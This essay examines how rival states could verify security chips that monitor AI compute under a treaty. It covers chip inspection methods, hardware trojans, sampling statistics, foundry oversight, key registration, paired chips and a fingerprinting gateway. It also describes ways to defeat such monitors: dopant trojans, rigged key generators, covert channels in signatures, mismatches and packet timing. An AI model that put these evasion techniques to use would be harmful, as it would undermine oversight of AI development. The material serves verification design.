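Laboratory chip imaging is getting faster. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged part of a 130 nm chip inside a modified electron microscope. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, enough to show the chip's 160 nm-wide wires clearly. The scan took just over ten hours, compared with about 240 for the same region with their previous detector, and they think two hours would have produced a similar image.

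The scanned region was about 1,200 cubic micrometres, in a slice 3.3 micrometres thick. Scanning all of Basilisk, the 34-square-millimetre chip made with open tools, would take more than 100 years at ten hours per region of this size, and more than 20 years at two hours. Laboratory X-rays could settle a dispute about one suspicious spot, but they could not replace the electron microscope for scanning a whole chip.

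Researchers often call these methods non-destructive, which can be misleading. Fonseca and colleagues had to grind away most of the chip before the scan. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) calls a similar method non-destructive because inspectors can repeat the measurement, but says the chip stops working during preparation.

### Changes that leave every shape alone

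A foundry makes transistors by adding traces of other elements to the silicon, a step called doping. Changing the doping can alter what a transistor does while every shape still matches the layout. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware trojans* that such changes could make a random-number generator's output guessable while the generator still passed its own tests.

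Huang says that infrared imaging and X-ray ptychography cannot detect doping changes. Huang says the same of electron microscopes, which is too strong, because Dorschel and colleagues cite techniques that make differences in doping visible. They expect that getting images of even quality across an entire chip would be expensive. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially for large chips made with the newest technology. It may be less difficult for a treaty module, which would be small and could use an old process. The states might also limit the imaging to the noise source and the circuits that handle keys.

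In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) are less worried about changes in doping, because they think these are so simple, and give an attacker so little control, that tests after manufacture can detect them. That may be true of most circuits, but a rigged noise source could pass such tests.

### Electrical tests and the known-good chip

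Electrical tests leave the chip intact, so the states could run them on every module. In a functional test, engineers send inputs to the chip and check the outputs. This can detect a change that affects ordinary operation, but not one triggered only by a rare input that the engineers don't try.

Side-channel tests measure the chip's power use, timing or magnetic field while it runs. Extra circuitry can affect these even before it is triggered. Trippel and colleagues explain that the two kinds of test complement each other, since functional tests tend to find simple triggers and side-channel tests tend to find complex ones. But they point to a 2016 attack that was likely to escape both because it was small and hard to trigger by accident.

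Side-channel tests are limited mainly by the size of the change they can detect. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans* says that they typically miss anything smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original circuit. For a circuit as large as Adams Bridge, Caliptra's signature block, that threshold is roughly 100 to 1,000 gates. Replacing two or three cells with look-alikes adds no gates. Dorschel and colleagues did not test whether electrical measurements could detect their swaps, but expect detection to be very difficult.

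Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, took a more detailed measurement. They placed a thin diamond on a chip and used the light it gave off to map the magnetic field from the currents below. Each map had 600 by 600 points about six micrometres apart and took one to five minutes. A machine-learning program then grouped the maps, and could separate altered circuits from unaltered ones when the trigger made up as little as 0.5% of the logic, which would be nearly 6,000 gates in Adams Bridge. They also removed the chip's package to get the diamond close enough, and used a reprogrammable chip in place of specially manufactured ones.

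Many side-channel methods require a known-good chip for comparison. The states would not have one at first, because every chip comes from the foundry they are trying to check. They could record a chip's power use and magnetic field, then take it apart and inspect it with the electron microscope. If it matched the layout, the recordings would become a reference for the remaining chips, although the reference would be no more reliable than the inspection.

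Ashok and colleagues compare the chips with each other, so they don't need a reference. This can detect a foundry that altered only some of the chips. If the foundry altered all of them in the same way, they would all fall into one group and nothing would look unusual. Taking a few chips apart, by contrast, works best when every chip has the same alteration.

Designers can also leave a foundry less room for additions by packing the layout tightly. Trippel and colleagues wrote a program that counts the places where particular attacks would still fit. In more than 60 layouts of three designs, they found that even the effective defences left tens to thousands of openings. They also note that a foundry usually has about three months to make a chip, which limits its time to find a good opening. A state's laboratory that knew the frozen design years in advance would have much longer to look.

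| Method | What it can show | Does the chip survive? | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | Nearly every standard cell | No | Look-alike cells, doping, upper wiring |
| Infrared photograph | Large blocks and the size of memories | Yes, on its circuit board | Changes to single gates |
| Synchrotron X-rays | Transistors and wiring in three dimensions | Sometimes; the sharpest image needed a cut-out piece | Doping |
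| Laboratory X-rays | Wiring in a tiny region of an older chip | No, because of the preparation | Everything outside that region |
| Functional tests | Wrong answers to the inputs tried | Yes | Changes with a rare trigger |
| Power and magnetic measurements | Activity from extra circuitry | Yes, though some need the package removed | Small changes, or the same change in every chip |

### Why a reprogrammable chip may be easier to check

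Ashok and colleagues used an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that consists mostly of a few kinds of block repeated thousands of times in a regular grid. A configuration file sets each block's logic operation and its connections to the other blocks. The states could load the security module's circuit into an FPGA, so they would not need a special chip.

Repeated blocks should make the chip easier to inspect. Inspectors can compare each block with its neighbours, and an altered one should stand out even without the manufacturer's layout. Engineers can also load circuits that test one block after another, which they couldn't do on a chip with fixed wiring.

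The foundry also doesn't know where the important circuits will be. Suppose an FPGA has 10,000 logic blocks, the foundry has altered one of them, and the circuit that handles the private key uses 100. If the states choose those 100 blocks at random after manufacture, there is a 1% chance that the altered block is among them. The foundry could alter every block, but then inspectors would need to examine only a small part of the chip to find the change.

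These advantages do not extend to the FPGA's irregular fixed circuits, which load the configuration, manage the clocks and communicate with the outside. A foundry could alter the loading circuit so that it changed the configuration or copied the keys. Commercial manufacturers keep these circuits secret. They would need the same inspection as any other chip, so the benefit of using an FPGA depends on how small the designers can make them. An FPGA is also larger and slower than a dedicated chip with the same function, and the states would have to stop the host from loading a different configuration.

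### How many chips to destroy

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining in detail the chips in a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. This is a form of what cryptographers call cut and choose, which Bellemare also recommends for destructive inspection. The manufacturer delivers more chips than the states need, and the inspectors choose which ones to destroy.

Suppose the foundry has altered n chips. Inspectors examine a randomly chosen share p of all the chips, and an examination recognises an altered chip with probability d. Each altered chip then has a probability of p × d of being the one that exposes the foundry, and a probability of 1 − pd of escaping. All n escape with probability (1 − pd)^n, so:

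chance of detecting at least one = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If inspectors examine a random one in every 1,000 chips (p = 1/1000) and always recognise an alteration (d = 1), they have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered chip if the foundry has altered 1,000, but only about a 1% chance if it has altered ten. If the examination can't recognise the alteration (d = 0), the chance is zero however many chips the inspectors destroy.

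Aarne and Petrie get the same 63%, but in a footnote they wrongly describe 1 − (1 − p)^n as the probability that inspectors sample none of the altered chips. It is the probability that inspectors sample at least one. The probability of sampling none is (1 − p)^n, or 37% in this example.

The table shows the chance of detection when d = 1.

| Altered chips | 1 in 1,000 examined | 1 in 100 examined | 1 in 10 examined |
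|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 26% of the chips. A data centre that needed 10,000 modules would have to order around 13,500. That may be affordable for cheap security chips, but the microscope time needed to examine some 3,500 of them would be a problem. Aarne and Petrie allow for this by suggesting that only some of the sampled devices go through the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging. But if inspectors image only a tenth of a one-in-1,000 sample, they image one chip in 10,000, and the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips falls from 63% to under 10%.

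How well sampling works depends on what the attacker wants. A host state hiding a very large training run would need false reports from many modules, so even a small sample would be a real deterrent. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker who wants to get a powerful model out of the protected hardware may need only one compromised device. An inspecting state that wanted to steal the host's model through a rigged module might also need only one, so sampling offers little protection against either attack.

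The formula also assumes that each examination succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely if the method consistently misses some kinds of alteration. Suppose the foundry has altered 5,000 chips, inspectors examine one in 1,000, and d is 0.5. If the examinations were independent, the chance of detection would be 92%. But d = 0.5 could instead mean that there is a 50% chance that the method can't recognise this kind of alteration on any chip. The chance of detection would then be just under 50%, and destroying more chips would not raise it above 50%. The states would do better to remove look-alike cells from the design, or to examine some samples with a different method.

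The selection must also be random and unpredictable. If the foundry knew which chips the inspectors would take, it could make sure those were clean. The states could wait until the foundry has finished the whole batch, number every chip, and then draw the sample with the commit-and-reveal method described earlier for choosing constants. Each state should examine part of the sample in its own laboratory so that it does not have to trust a clean result from its rival's.

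## Who could manufacture the chips

Taking apart a sample of chips can expose a dishonest foundry, but it may miss a look-alike cell or a change in doping. Observers inside the factory could also catch these changes, because the foundry would have to alter a mask or machine settings to make them. The states therefore have to decide where to make the chips and who may observe production.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defences from design through fabrication and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes several layers of defence, with the strictest checks reserved for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. A module that signs treaty reports would be one of these chips. The paper also suggests neutral verification authorities and ways for companies to share production data without revealing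 trade secrets.

Petrie and colleagues doubted that rival states could find a neutral body to inspect AI development. A body that only inspected chip factories might be easier to accept, since it would learn a foundry's secrets but nothing about either state's AI models.

### How many chips a treaty would need

The number of modules needed depends mainly on where they are installed. If a treaty covered 20 million accelerators, which is only a guess at the scale, it would need 20 million modules at one per accelerator, or about 278,000 at one per enclosed rack of 72.

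Suppose also that the chip uses a 130 nm process and measures 50 square millimetres, about 1.5 times the size of Basilisk, the chip made with open tools. A 200 mm wafer has room for about 565 of these chips, and about 450 of them will be usable if 80% work. The table includes a third more chips for spares and destroyed samples, and uses an assumed price of $1,500 per wafer.

| One module for each | Modules | Wafers | At a commercial factory (20,000 wafers a month) | On a small line (1,000 a month) | Cost of wafers |
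|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of 72 accelerators | 278,000 | 820 | About a day | 25 days | $1.2 million |
| Server of 8 | 2.5 million | 7,400 | 11 days | 7 months | $11 million |
| Accelerator | 20 million | 59,000 | 3 months | 5 years | $89 million |

These times are shares of a factory's output. Any single wafer still takes a few months to pass through all the steps.

Capacity would therefore not be a serious obstacle in the United States, China, Europe or Japan. Of the four, China has the most factories for older processes. SMIC, its largest foundry, could process about a million 200 mm wafers a month in 2025, counting larger wafers by area. The biggest order in the table is about 6% of that. GlobalFoundries has a large plant in Dresden, and TSMC's first Japanese factory was designed for about 55,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers a month. In the United States, SkyWater's *Securing the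 Skies* offers shared production runs at 90 and 130 nm, which would suit prototypes.

Far fewer factories have an open process design kit. None of the three kits described earlier comes from China or Japan, so a foundry in either country would probably have to share its confidential files with both states.

Using an old process also avoids a problem the US military has with its own chips. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) warns that as long as foreign companies lead the industry, the military cannot have a chip that is both "trusted" and among the most advanced. Leading manufacturers don't seek the military's business and sometimes avoid it. A treaty body would have the same difficulty with the fast encryption chip in a network card, but not with a small module that protects keys.

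### How much effort an attacker could spend

The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom chips in US military systems, based on the attacks that a system must withstand. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Access the attacker needs | Technology | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One easy point, such as a network connected to the internet | Public tools and research | Up to about 6 person-years |
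| 2 | One difficult point, such as an isolated network, or several easy ones | Methods that researchers have shown to be practical | Up to 50 person-years |
| 3 | Several difficult points | Anything feasible, even if nobody has built it yet | A national programme |

Level 3 is for systems whose failure could threaten the country's existence. A treaty module should probably meet Level 3 too, since the attackers are governments and a successful deception could hide a very large AI project.

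The NSA counts a foreign-owned company in the supply chain as an easy point of access. By that standard, a Chinese foundry would fail an American review before anyone examined its chips, and a Chinese agency using the same rule would reject an American foundry.

Another rule is that neighbouring components must have the same level if they trust each other or share an unfiltered connection. A module that accepted an accelerator's operation count without checking it would therefore be only as well protected as the accelerator. Ilhan and colleagues' idea of stricter checks for the most important chips works only if those chips don't rely on less protected ones.

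The NSA's guidance for custom chips is still incomplete. On 25 August 2026 the agency released a catalogue of threats and a set of recommended practices for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one purpose. The catalogue has 18 categories of attack, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The recommendations cover only level 1, and *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes them as the first of three planned reports. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists recommendations for reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) at all three levels, the last of them from June 2023. This slightly favours building the module from an FPGA.

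Rambus, which sells security designs to chip makers, describes the level 1 report in more detail. Military programmes must use suppliers that the Pentagon has accredited unless they request a waiver, and they should add checks if any step falls outside the accredited chain. The report covers the process from a chip's requirements to its delivery, including masks, wafers, testing, loading data specific to each chip, and packaging.

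This approach doesn't fully carry over to a treaty, because rival states have no common authority to accredit suppliers. The report also generally leaves confidentiality to other rules, but a host state would want to know that the chip could not leak the state's secrets.

### Where to make them

The states have five main options. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a few hundred thousand modules and exclude chip design.

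| Arrangement | Whom a state must trust | What it can observe | Most likely failure | Cost and capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry in one rival state, with joint oversight | For the other state, its observers and their equipment | Whatever the foundry's government permits | The foundry's government deceives or expels the observers | A few million dollars, plus oversight; ample capacity |
| Foundry in a third state | The company, its government and its suppliers | The same for both states, by contract | One rival secretly influences the company | Similar |
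| Separate production by each side | Its own foundry, and its rival's for half the modules | Everything at home; samples from the other side | One side alters its own chips | Two sets of masks and checks; ample capacity |
| Dedicated line run by a treaty body | The body's staff and the makers of its machines | Nearly everything | Recruited staff, delays or poor quality | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars; about 1,000 wafers a month |
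| Layers divided between two foundries | Both foundries, for different layers | Half-finished wafers when they change hands | The first foundry alters the transistors | Extra transport and more failed chips; few willing foundries |

A foundry in a rival state would be the quickest to use, but that state would control the building, the police and the power supply, and could put pressure on the employees. AVNG, a plutonium detector built in Russia, had the same weakness. SkyWater, a US foundry, has an open-source process design kit and a suitable manufacturing process, but it advertises its services to defence contractors, which would do little to reassure China.

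A commercial foundry can also change hands. The US military's Trusted Foundry Program long relied on two IBM plants, at Burlington and East Fishkill. In 2015 they passed to GlobalFoundries, whose main owner was Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. The National Academies report *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) found no alternative to the programme's model at the time. The Pentagon was negotiating with the new owner and helping military programmes buy in advance all the chips they would ever need. Treaty states could also buy all their chips in advance, because 820 wafers would fit into one short production run. They could have observers watch that run closely, then withdraw them and store the spare chips.

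A third state could make the chips as a compromise, but its foundry would also need joint oversight, because the state may be less neutral than it appears. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which valued Switzerland's neutrality. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had weakened many of its machines. Any foundry also depends on complex machines from a few countries, mainly the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and on visits from the suppliers' technicians. The advantage of a third state is that neither rival can easily expel the other's observers.

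If the two states manufactured chips separately, each would still have to trust chips made by its rival. If each made the modules for its own data centres, it would have to inspect the other's data centres using the other's chips. If they exchanged chips, each would have to host the other's. The states could instead mix the two kinds at random, so that about half the modules in every data centre came from each side. If the host's foundry then made its modules report only half the work they measured, the reported total would be 75% of the true figure, and the host could exceed the cap by a third. Comparing the two kinds of module would probably expose this. But if the inspecting state's foundry had added a leak, half the data centre would still leak information.

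The two foundries also couldn't use the same layout. Each has its own rules for the width and spacing of wires, even for processes with the same nanometre label. The states would have to approve two layouts of the same netlist, or one foundry would have to teach the other its process. Chip companies often did this in the 1970s and 1980s, when customers wanted a second supplier. Today an American foundry would need a US licence to teach SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since 2020.

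A dedicated line would give observers the best view, because the factory would have no other customers whose secrets it had to protect. If the factory cost $500 million, which is a guess for a small one using an old process, and made 278,000 modules, it would add about $1,800 to the price of each. That is less than 0.1% of the price of a rack of 72 accelerators, which costs more than $2 million at $30,000 per accelerator. Time and expertise are bigger problems than cost, because a new line takes years to reach acceptable quality and its engineers would quite possibly have to come from the rivals' own chip industries.

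### Splitting the layers between two foundries

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest wires, then a second foundry adds the remaining wires. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) describes this as a mixture of trusted and untrusted production. Chip design companies can rarely afford their own advanced foundry, but they might find or build a trusted one for the upper wires, which are larger and easier to make. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored much of this research.

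The method depends largely on secrecy. The first foundry sees thousands of gates without most of the connections between them, so it has trouble working out which gates handle the keys. Under a treaty, both states would have the complete layout, and so would any foundry that took orders from one of them. The first foundry could then find the noise source in the layout and weaken it.

The states could restore some of the secrecy with a gate array. The first foundry would make a grid of identical gates. After the wafers were finished, the states would choose a random arrangement for the circuit, generate the wiring and have the other foundry add it. The first foundry would then have to alter many gates to make it likely that it affected the right ones, as it would with an FPGA. Software took about 26 hours to produce Basilisk's layout, so the states could choose the arrangement this late, although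 both would need time to check the result. The memories and the noise source would still be in fixed places, and the chip would be larger.

Splitting the layers between two foundries makes the chips easier to inspect, even if the layout is public. The lower wires are still uncovered when the half-finished wafers arrive at the second foundry, so inspectors could photograph every chip without grinding anything away. However, foundries rarely accept outside wafers, because dirt from another factory can contaminate their machines and the new layers must line up precisely with the old ones.

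### Watching the production line

Aarne and Petrie list six main kinds of safeguard, which would help in any of these arrangements. The first is to lock the machines to the approved design, so that nobody can produce another design without permission from an international representative.

Most machines in a chip factory, such as furnaces and the implanters that dope silicon by shooting atoms into it, follow recipes that suit any chip made in the same process. The chip's design is in the masks, so the states would mainly have to control the masks and record the recipes. A foundry that wanted to dope only the transistors in the noise source would need an altered mask or an extra one. If the agreed process used 30 masks, the lithography machines' logs should show 30 exposures in the right order, and the foundry would have to explain any extra exposure.

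The masks may be the best place for a joint inspection. The pattern on a mask is usually four or five times as large as on the chip, and inspectors can examine it without damaging it. One set of masks also determines the shapes on all the chips. The states could compare every mask with the approved layout, then keep the set under two locks between uses. For the comparison, inspectors would need the foundry's correction rules, because foundries slightly distort the shapes on a mask to compensate for blurring. The US military considered masks important enough to plan a programme, starting in fiscal year 2017, to establish a trusted domestic supplier.

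The second safeguard is to keep one person from each major bloc on site at all times, along with cameras and strict control over who enters. Covering one post takes about five people, so two blocs at four sites (the mask workshop, the foundry, the packaging plant and the testing plant) would need 40 people, or about $8 million a year if each costs $200,000. That is affordable, but one person can't follow a wafer through several hundred steps on dozens of machines, so the staff would mostly check seals, logs and cameras.

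Automatic records could help the treaty body check how the chips were made. The *MQA Report*, from the U.S. Air Force, describes a Pentagon approach called quantifiable assurance, which uses the quality-control data that commercial factories already collect at each step. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, reports a similar proposal to link the records of each step cryptographically, so that nobody can change one later without detection. But a foundry that controls the sensors can record false data from the start, so the treaty body would need some sensors of its own, at least on the implanters and lithography machines.

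Aarne and Petrie also want background checks on factory workers for links to intelligence agencies. These checks might catch a criminal, but a government could conceal its own agents' records. An agent with access to the layout file could alter it before the masks are made, which is another reason to compare the finished masks with the layout.

Third, outside laboratories should test every chip, and each chip should be assigned to a laboratory at random. If one of three laboratories works for the attacker and the attacker has altered ten chips, the probability that all ten go to that laboratory is (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000. Random assignment protects against a dishonest laboratory but not against an alteration that honest laboratories can't detect.

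The fourth safeguard applies the same idea to customers, who would get random selections of chips, so an attacker could not prepare a special batch for one data centre. If the foundry altered 100 chips out of 100,000 and the target received 10,000, only about ten of the altered chips would reach it. An attacker could still alter every chip and later send a secret trigger to the target's chips. Random assignment therefore forces an attacker to alter many chips, and inspectors who test a sample are then more likely to find an altered one, if they can recognise the change.

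Fifth, the chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging. The packaging matters most after the wafer has been cut up, because someone could then swap a few chips by hand.

The sixth safeguard is to have people try to defeat the other five. Aarne and Petrie would publish the oversight rules, offer rewards for finding weaknesses and regularly invite groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the process. An agency that found a good method might keep it secret. To avoid relying on agencies to report what they find, each state could secretly add altered chips to the samples that inspectors examine and count how many the inspectors catch. If they caught all 30 altered chips in a trial, their detection rate would probably be at least 90%, because a lower rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. This estimate would apply only to alterations like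 the ones in the trial.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that compromising even a few chips appears extremely difficult, because an attacker would have to defeat several largely independent safeguards. Their conclusion is weaker if one government can influence several of those safeguards. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each of four independent safeguards has about a 6% chance of getting past all four. If one government can corrupt three of them at once, its chance may be close to 50%.

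NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) examines this kind of cooperation. It notes that hardware Trojans are mainly a risk during design and manufacturing, while power measurements are more common once a chip is in use. A host state with its own foundry could combine the two. The foundry would alter the chip so that its power use leaked slightly more information about the key, and the host's laboratory would measure the leak and recover the key. Each step might look harmless to inspectors who considered only one stage.

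### Whether both capitals would accept Nuvoton

OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a useful example because it is already in production. Nuvoton, based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, sells the chip, but neither the factory that makes the wafers nor the process appears to be public. Nuvoton's own factory in Hsinchu uses small, 150 mm wafers and old processes that are probably too coarse for a chip with Earl Grey's memory and speed, so an outside foundry seems more likely. Earl Grey's built-in flash memory suggests a process of 28 nm or older, because flash is difficult to combine with smaller transistors.

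A state cannot assess a foundry or send observers there without knowing its name, so that missing information would be enough to rule out the present chips for a treaty. Nuvoton could name the foundry to both governments in confidence, and might agree to a separate production run, but no rival observed the production of the chips already in Chromebooks.

China already buys many Taiwanese chips, so the political obstacles would be greater than the commercial ones. Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a neutral third state, and Taipei might not admit Chinese officials to its chip factories. Beijing could also point to 2020, when US export rules led TSMC, Taiwan's largest foundry, to stop making chips for Huawei. If the US government could stop those deliveries, it might also be able to demand other favours from TSMC.

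Washington would accept chips made in Taiwan more readily, but not automatically. Nuvoton is a foreign-owned supplier, so it counts as an easy point of access on the NSA's scale. Chinese intelligence services also have strong reasons to recruit employees in Taiwan's chip industry. In a conflict over Taiwan, both states could lose their supply of replacement modules just when they most needed the monitoring to work.

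A German factory would avoid the dispute over Taiwan. IHP has already made security chips, although as a research institute it might struggle with an order of millions. But Germany is an American ally, and its intelligence service was the CIA's partner in Crypto AG. China would probably accept a German factory only if it could station observers there, keep its own copy of the mask inspection data and take a large share of the samples.

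### Packaging and key loading

Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German government study of supply chains, considers the packaging plant separately from the foundry. The plant could swap the chip, or add a second one between the genuine chip and its pins. Most large packaging plants are in Asia, and the states could easily watch the foundry closely but neglect these plants, where loose chips lie in trays.

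They could make a swap much harder by registering the chips first. The procedure might be as follows:

1. While the chips are still joined together on the wafer, a testing machine touches each one with fine needles and supplies power.
2. The chip generates a first key pair, and both states' observers record the public key and the chip's position on the wafer.
3. The packaging plant saws up the wafer and packages the chips.
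4. A laboratory that the plant doesn't control asks each packaged chip to sign a random number. A substitute doesn't have the registered private key, so it fails.
5. The laboratory X-rays the package for added components.
6. The chip generates the key pair it will use for treaty reports, signs the new public key with the first private key and permanently closes its test state.

The X-ray is necessary because a chip inserted between the genuine one and the pins could pass step 4 by forwarding the question to the genuine chip. Speed should not be a problem. At five seconds per chip, one machine could register 278,000 modules in about 16 days, and ten machines could register 20 million in under four months.

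No outside machine should hold the private key, because its operator could keep a copy. The chip should generate its own key and mix in values from outside, as Caliptra allows. Under a treaty, each state could supply one secret value. That value would protect the key from the other state as long as the chip mixed the values as specified and erased them. But each state would have to protect the machine that supplies its value and could not let the other state open it.

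Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, which considers how to make the whole chip supply chain verifiable, examines whether inspection can show that a chip's embedded keys are trustworthy. Inspection can show that the circuit for generating keys matches the design, as far as the microscope can see. Registration can't show this, because a rigged chip could ignore every random value, calculate its private key from its serial number with a secret formula, and still pass all six steps. The author of the formula could then sign reports that appear to come from the chip.

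## Using one device from each side instead of a shared chip

In one design route that Aarne and Petrie describe, each state or bloc of states designs and manufactures its own chip to the same agreed specification. Both chips receive the same inputs, and a report counts only if their outputs match. A state that rigged the key generator in a shared chip could forge that chip's reports, but with two chips it would also need a signature from the chip its rival made. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the result if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

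Petrie and Aarne compare this to lockstep, which engineers use to detect faults in safety equipment. Earl Grey's two copies of the Ibex processor also run in lockstep, but they come from the same design and factory, so a Trojan could affect both in the same way. Rival states would be unlikely to build the same Trojan into their separate chips.

### How two chips check each other

Suppose again that a treaty caps any training run at 10^26 operations. Each rack has one chip from the host state and one from the inspecting state. Each chip adds up the same operation counts and writes a message such as "total below 10^26 FLOP". A small circuit, the comparator, checks that the messages are identical. Each chip then signs the message with its own key, and the inspecting state accepts the report only if both signatures are valid.

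| Which chips are dishonest | What the comparison prevents | What can still leak to the inspecting state | Who can stop the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A false report caused by a fault in one chip | Nothing beyond the agreed report | Nobody on purpose, though a fault can delay a report |
| The host state's | A false total | Nothing beyond the agreed report | The host state |
| The inspecting state's | A false accusation, or secrets hidden in the message | About one bit for each deliberate mismatch | The inspecting state |
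| Both, each serving its own maker | Either state's false message, because the other chip will not produce the same one | About one bit for each deliberate mismatch | Either state |
| Both, working together | Nothing | Anything the report has room for | Either state |

The last case requires the two states to collude, or one of them to infiltrate the other's chip project. A flaw in the specification could be just as harmful, because both chips would follow it. If the states also built their chips from the same RTL code, both chips would have any flaws in that code. The states could each write their own code, but small differences in how the chips behaved might then cause mismatches even when nobody was cheating.

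The comparison also can't correct false inputs, because a closed accelerator could give both chips the same false count.

Cost is a smaller problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two devices might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI hardware. The increase would be much lower for small, cheap chips with one pair per rack.

### Voting among three chips

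With two chips, either state can block every report. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a third chip and acting on any result that two of the three support. The system would then keep working even if one chip were rigged.

However, any two chips could now outvote the third. Suppose each chip independently has a 10% chance of being rigged, and that rigged chips cooperate.

| Rule | Chance that rigged chips can pass a false report | Chance that they can only block reports |
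|---|---|---|
| Two chips, both must match | 1% | 18% |
| Three chips, two must match | 2.8% | 0% |
| Three chips, all must match | 0.1% | 27% |

The risks would not be independent, because the third chip would probably come from a third state, and one rival might secretly control its maker, as the CIA and West German intelligence controlled Crypto AG. That rival would then have two of the three votes and could approve a false report or a leak over the other's objection, whereas with two chips each rival keeps a veto.

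The states could therefore require approval from every chip before any information leaves the data centre, but from only a majority to keep the accelerators running, so that no single state could shut them down.

### What the two chips still share

Both states have to trust the comparator if it decides whether a message may leave or an accelerator may continue. Comparing two 256-bit fingerprints takes only 511 gates (256 to check the pairs of bits and 255 to combine the results), which engineers could build from separate parts large enough to see. But the host state has the device in its building and could wire a path around the comparator, so the comparator needs a secure enclosure that both states trust, such as the double casing described earlier.

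Either state can program its chip to produce an output that doesn't match the other's, then blame its rival. If a mismatch locks the accelerators, the inspecting state can halt the data centre's work. If it only stops the reports, the host state can interrupt the monitoring whenever it likes. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several manufacturers may increase the risk of sabotage by a single compromised chip. The states could keep a sealed record of the inputs and rerun them on spare chips to find out which original chip was wrong.

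The inspecting state's chip could also send information through mismatches, by disagreeing on some days and agreeing on others. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests agreeing on a maximum fault rate and investigating if it is exceeded. With one report a day, sending a 256-bit key at one bit per report would take more than eight months and cause a mismatch on about half the days. A code that used fewer mismatches would take longer.

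Many signature methods mix a fresh random number into every signature, and the two chips have different keys, so honest chips produce different signatures for the same message. The comparator can check that the messages match but can't do the same for the signatures, and a dishonest chip could hide information in its choice of random number. A method with only one valid signature per message would prevent this, but ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard that the NSA has chosen, allows many valid signatures for each message. Encryption raises a related problem because both chips need the same random session key, and neither state should be able to choose it.

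### A gateway that both states can watch

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a different use for devices from rival states. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on the connection between a data centre and the outside world and record a fingerprint of everything that crosses it, mainly to stop the host state from running a secret job and smuggling out the results. They say it needs no processor that both states trust.

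Networks carry data in packets, each of which has contents and a header with addresses and technical details. A packet containing part of a chatbot's answer would travel through the gateway as follows:

1. The packet leaves the accelerators and reaches a device called an active warden.
2. The warden cleans the header. It sets unused space to zero and replaces details that the sender could choose freely, so that they can't carry a hidden message. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right machine.
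3. The warden holds the packet briefly, perhaps for 10 milliseconds, and sends it out on a fixed schedule. This removes most of the information that someone could hide in its timing.
4. Another processor computes a fingerprint of the contents of an agreed group of packets.
5. Only the fingerprint goes to the inspecting state, over a separate optical fibre. The packet continues to the customer, and the host state keeps a copy of its contents.
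6. Later, the inspecting state picks fingerprints at random. For each one, the host state has to supply the matching data to a guarded facility, which checks the fingerprint and reruns the work that supposedly produced the data.

The inspecting state doesn't have to check every record. If the host state has misreported 0.1% of them, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record.

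### Watching through glass

The two states can check each other's processors because optical splitters copy the signals between them. A common type of splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes from one into the other. It contains no transistors or software. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, so a state can watch a signal without being able to change it. Cankaya argues in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that both states can inspect these parts far more easily than a chip.

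| Part of the gateway | Who has to trust it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Neither state | Both states' devices compare the cleaned headers with the agreed values |
| Fingerprint processor | The inspecting state | The host state computes the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic |
| Timing device on the fingerprint link | The host state | The inspecting state's processor compares what it sent with what came out |
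| Splitters and isolators | Both states | Both examine them, if necessary by taking samples to a laboratory |

The timing device protects the host state. Without it, the inspecting state's processor could send correct fingerprints but hide secrets in their exact timing or in subtle changes to the light. The host state's timing device receives each fingerprint as an electrical signal and sends it on as a new light signal.

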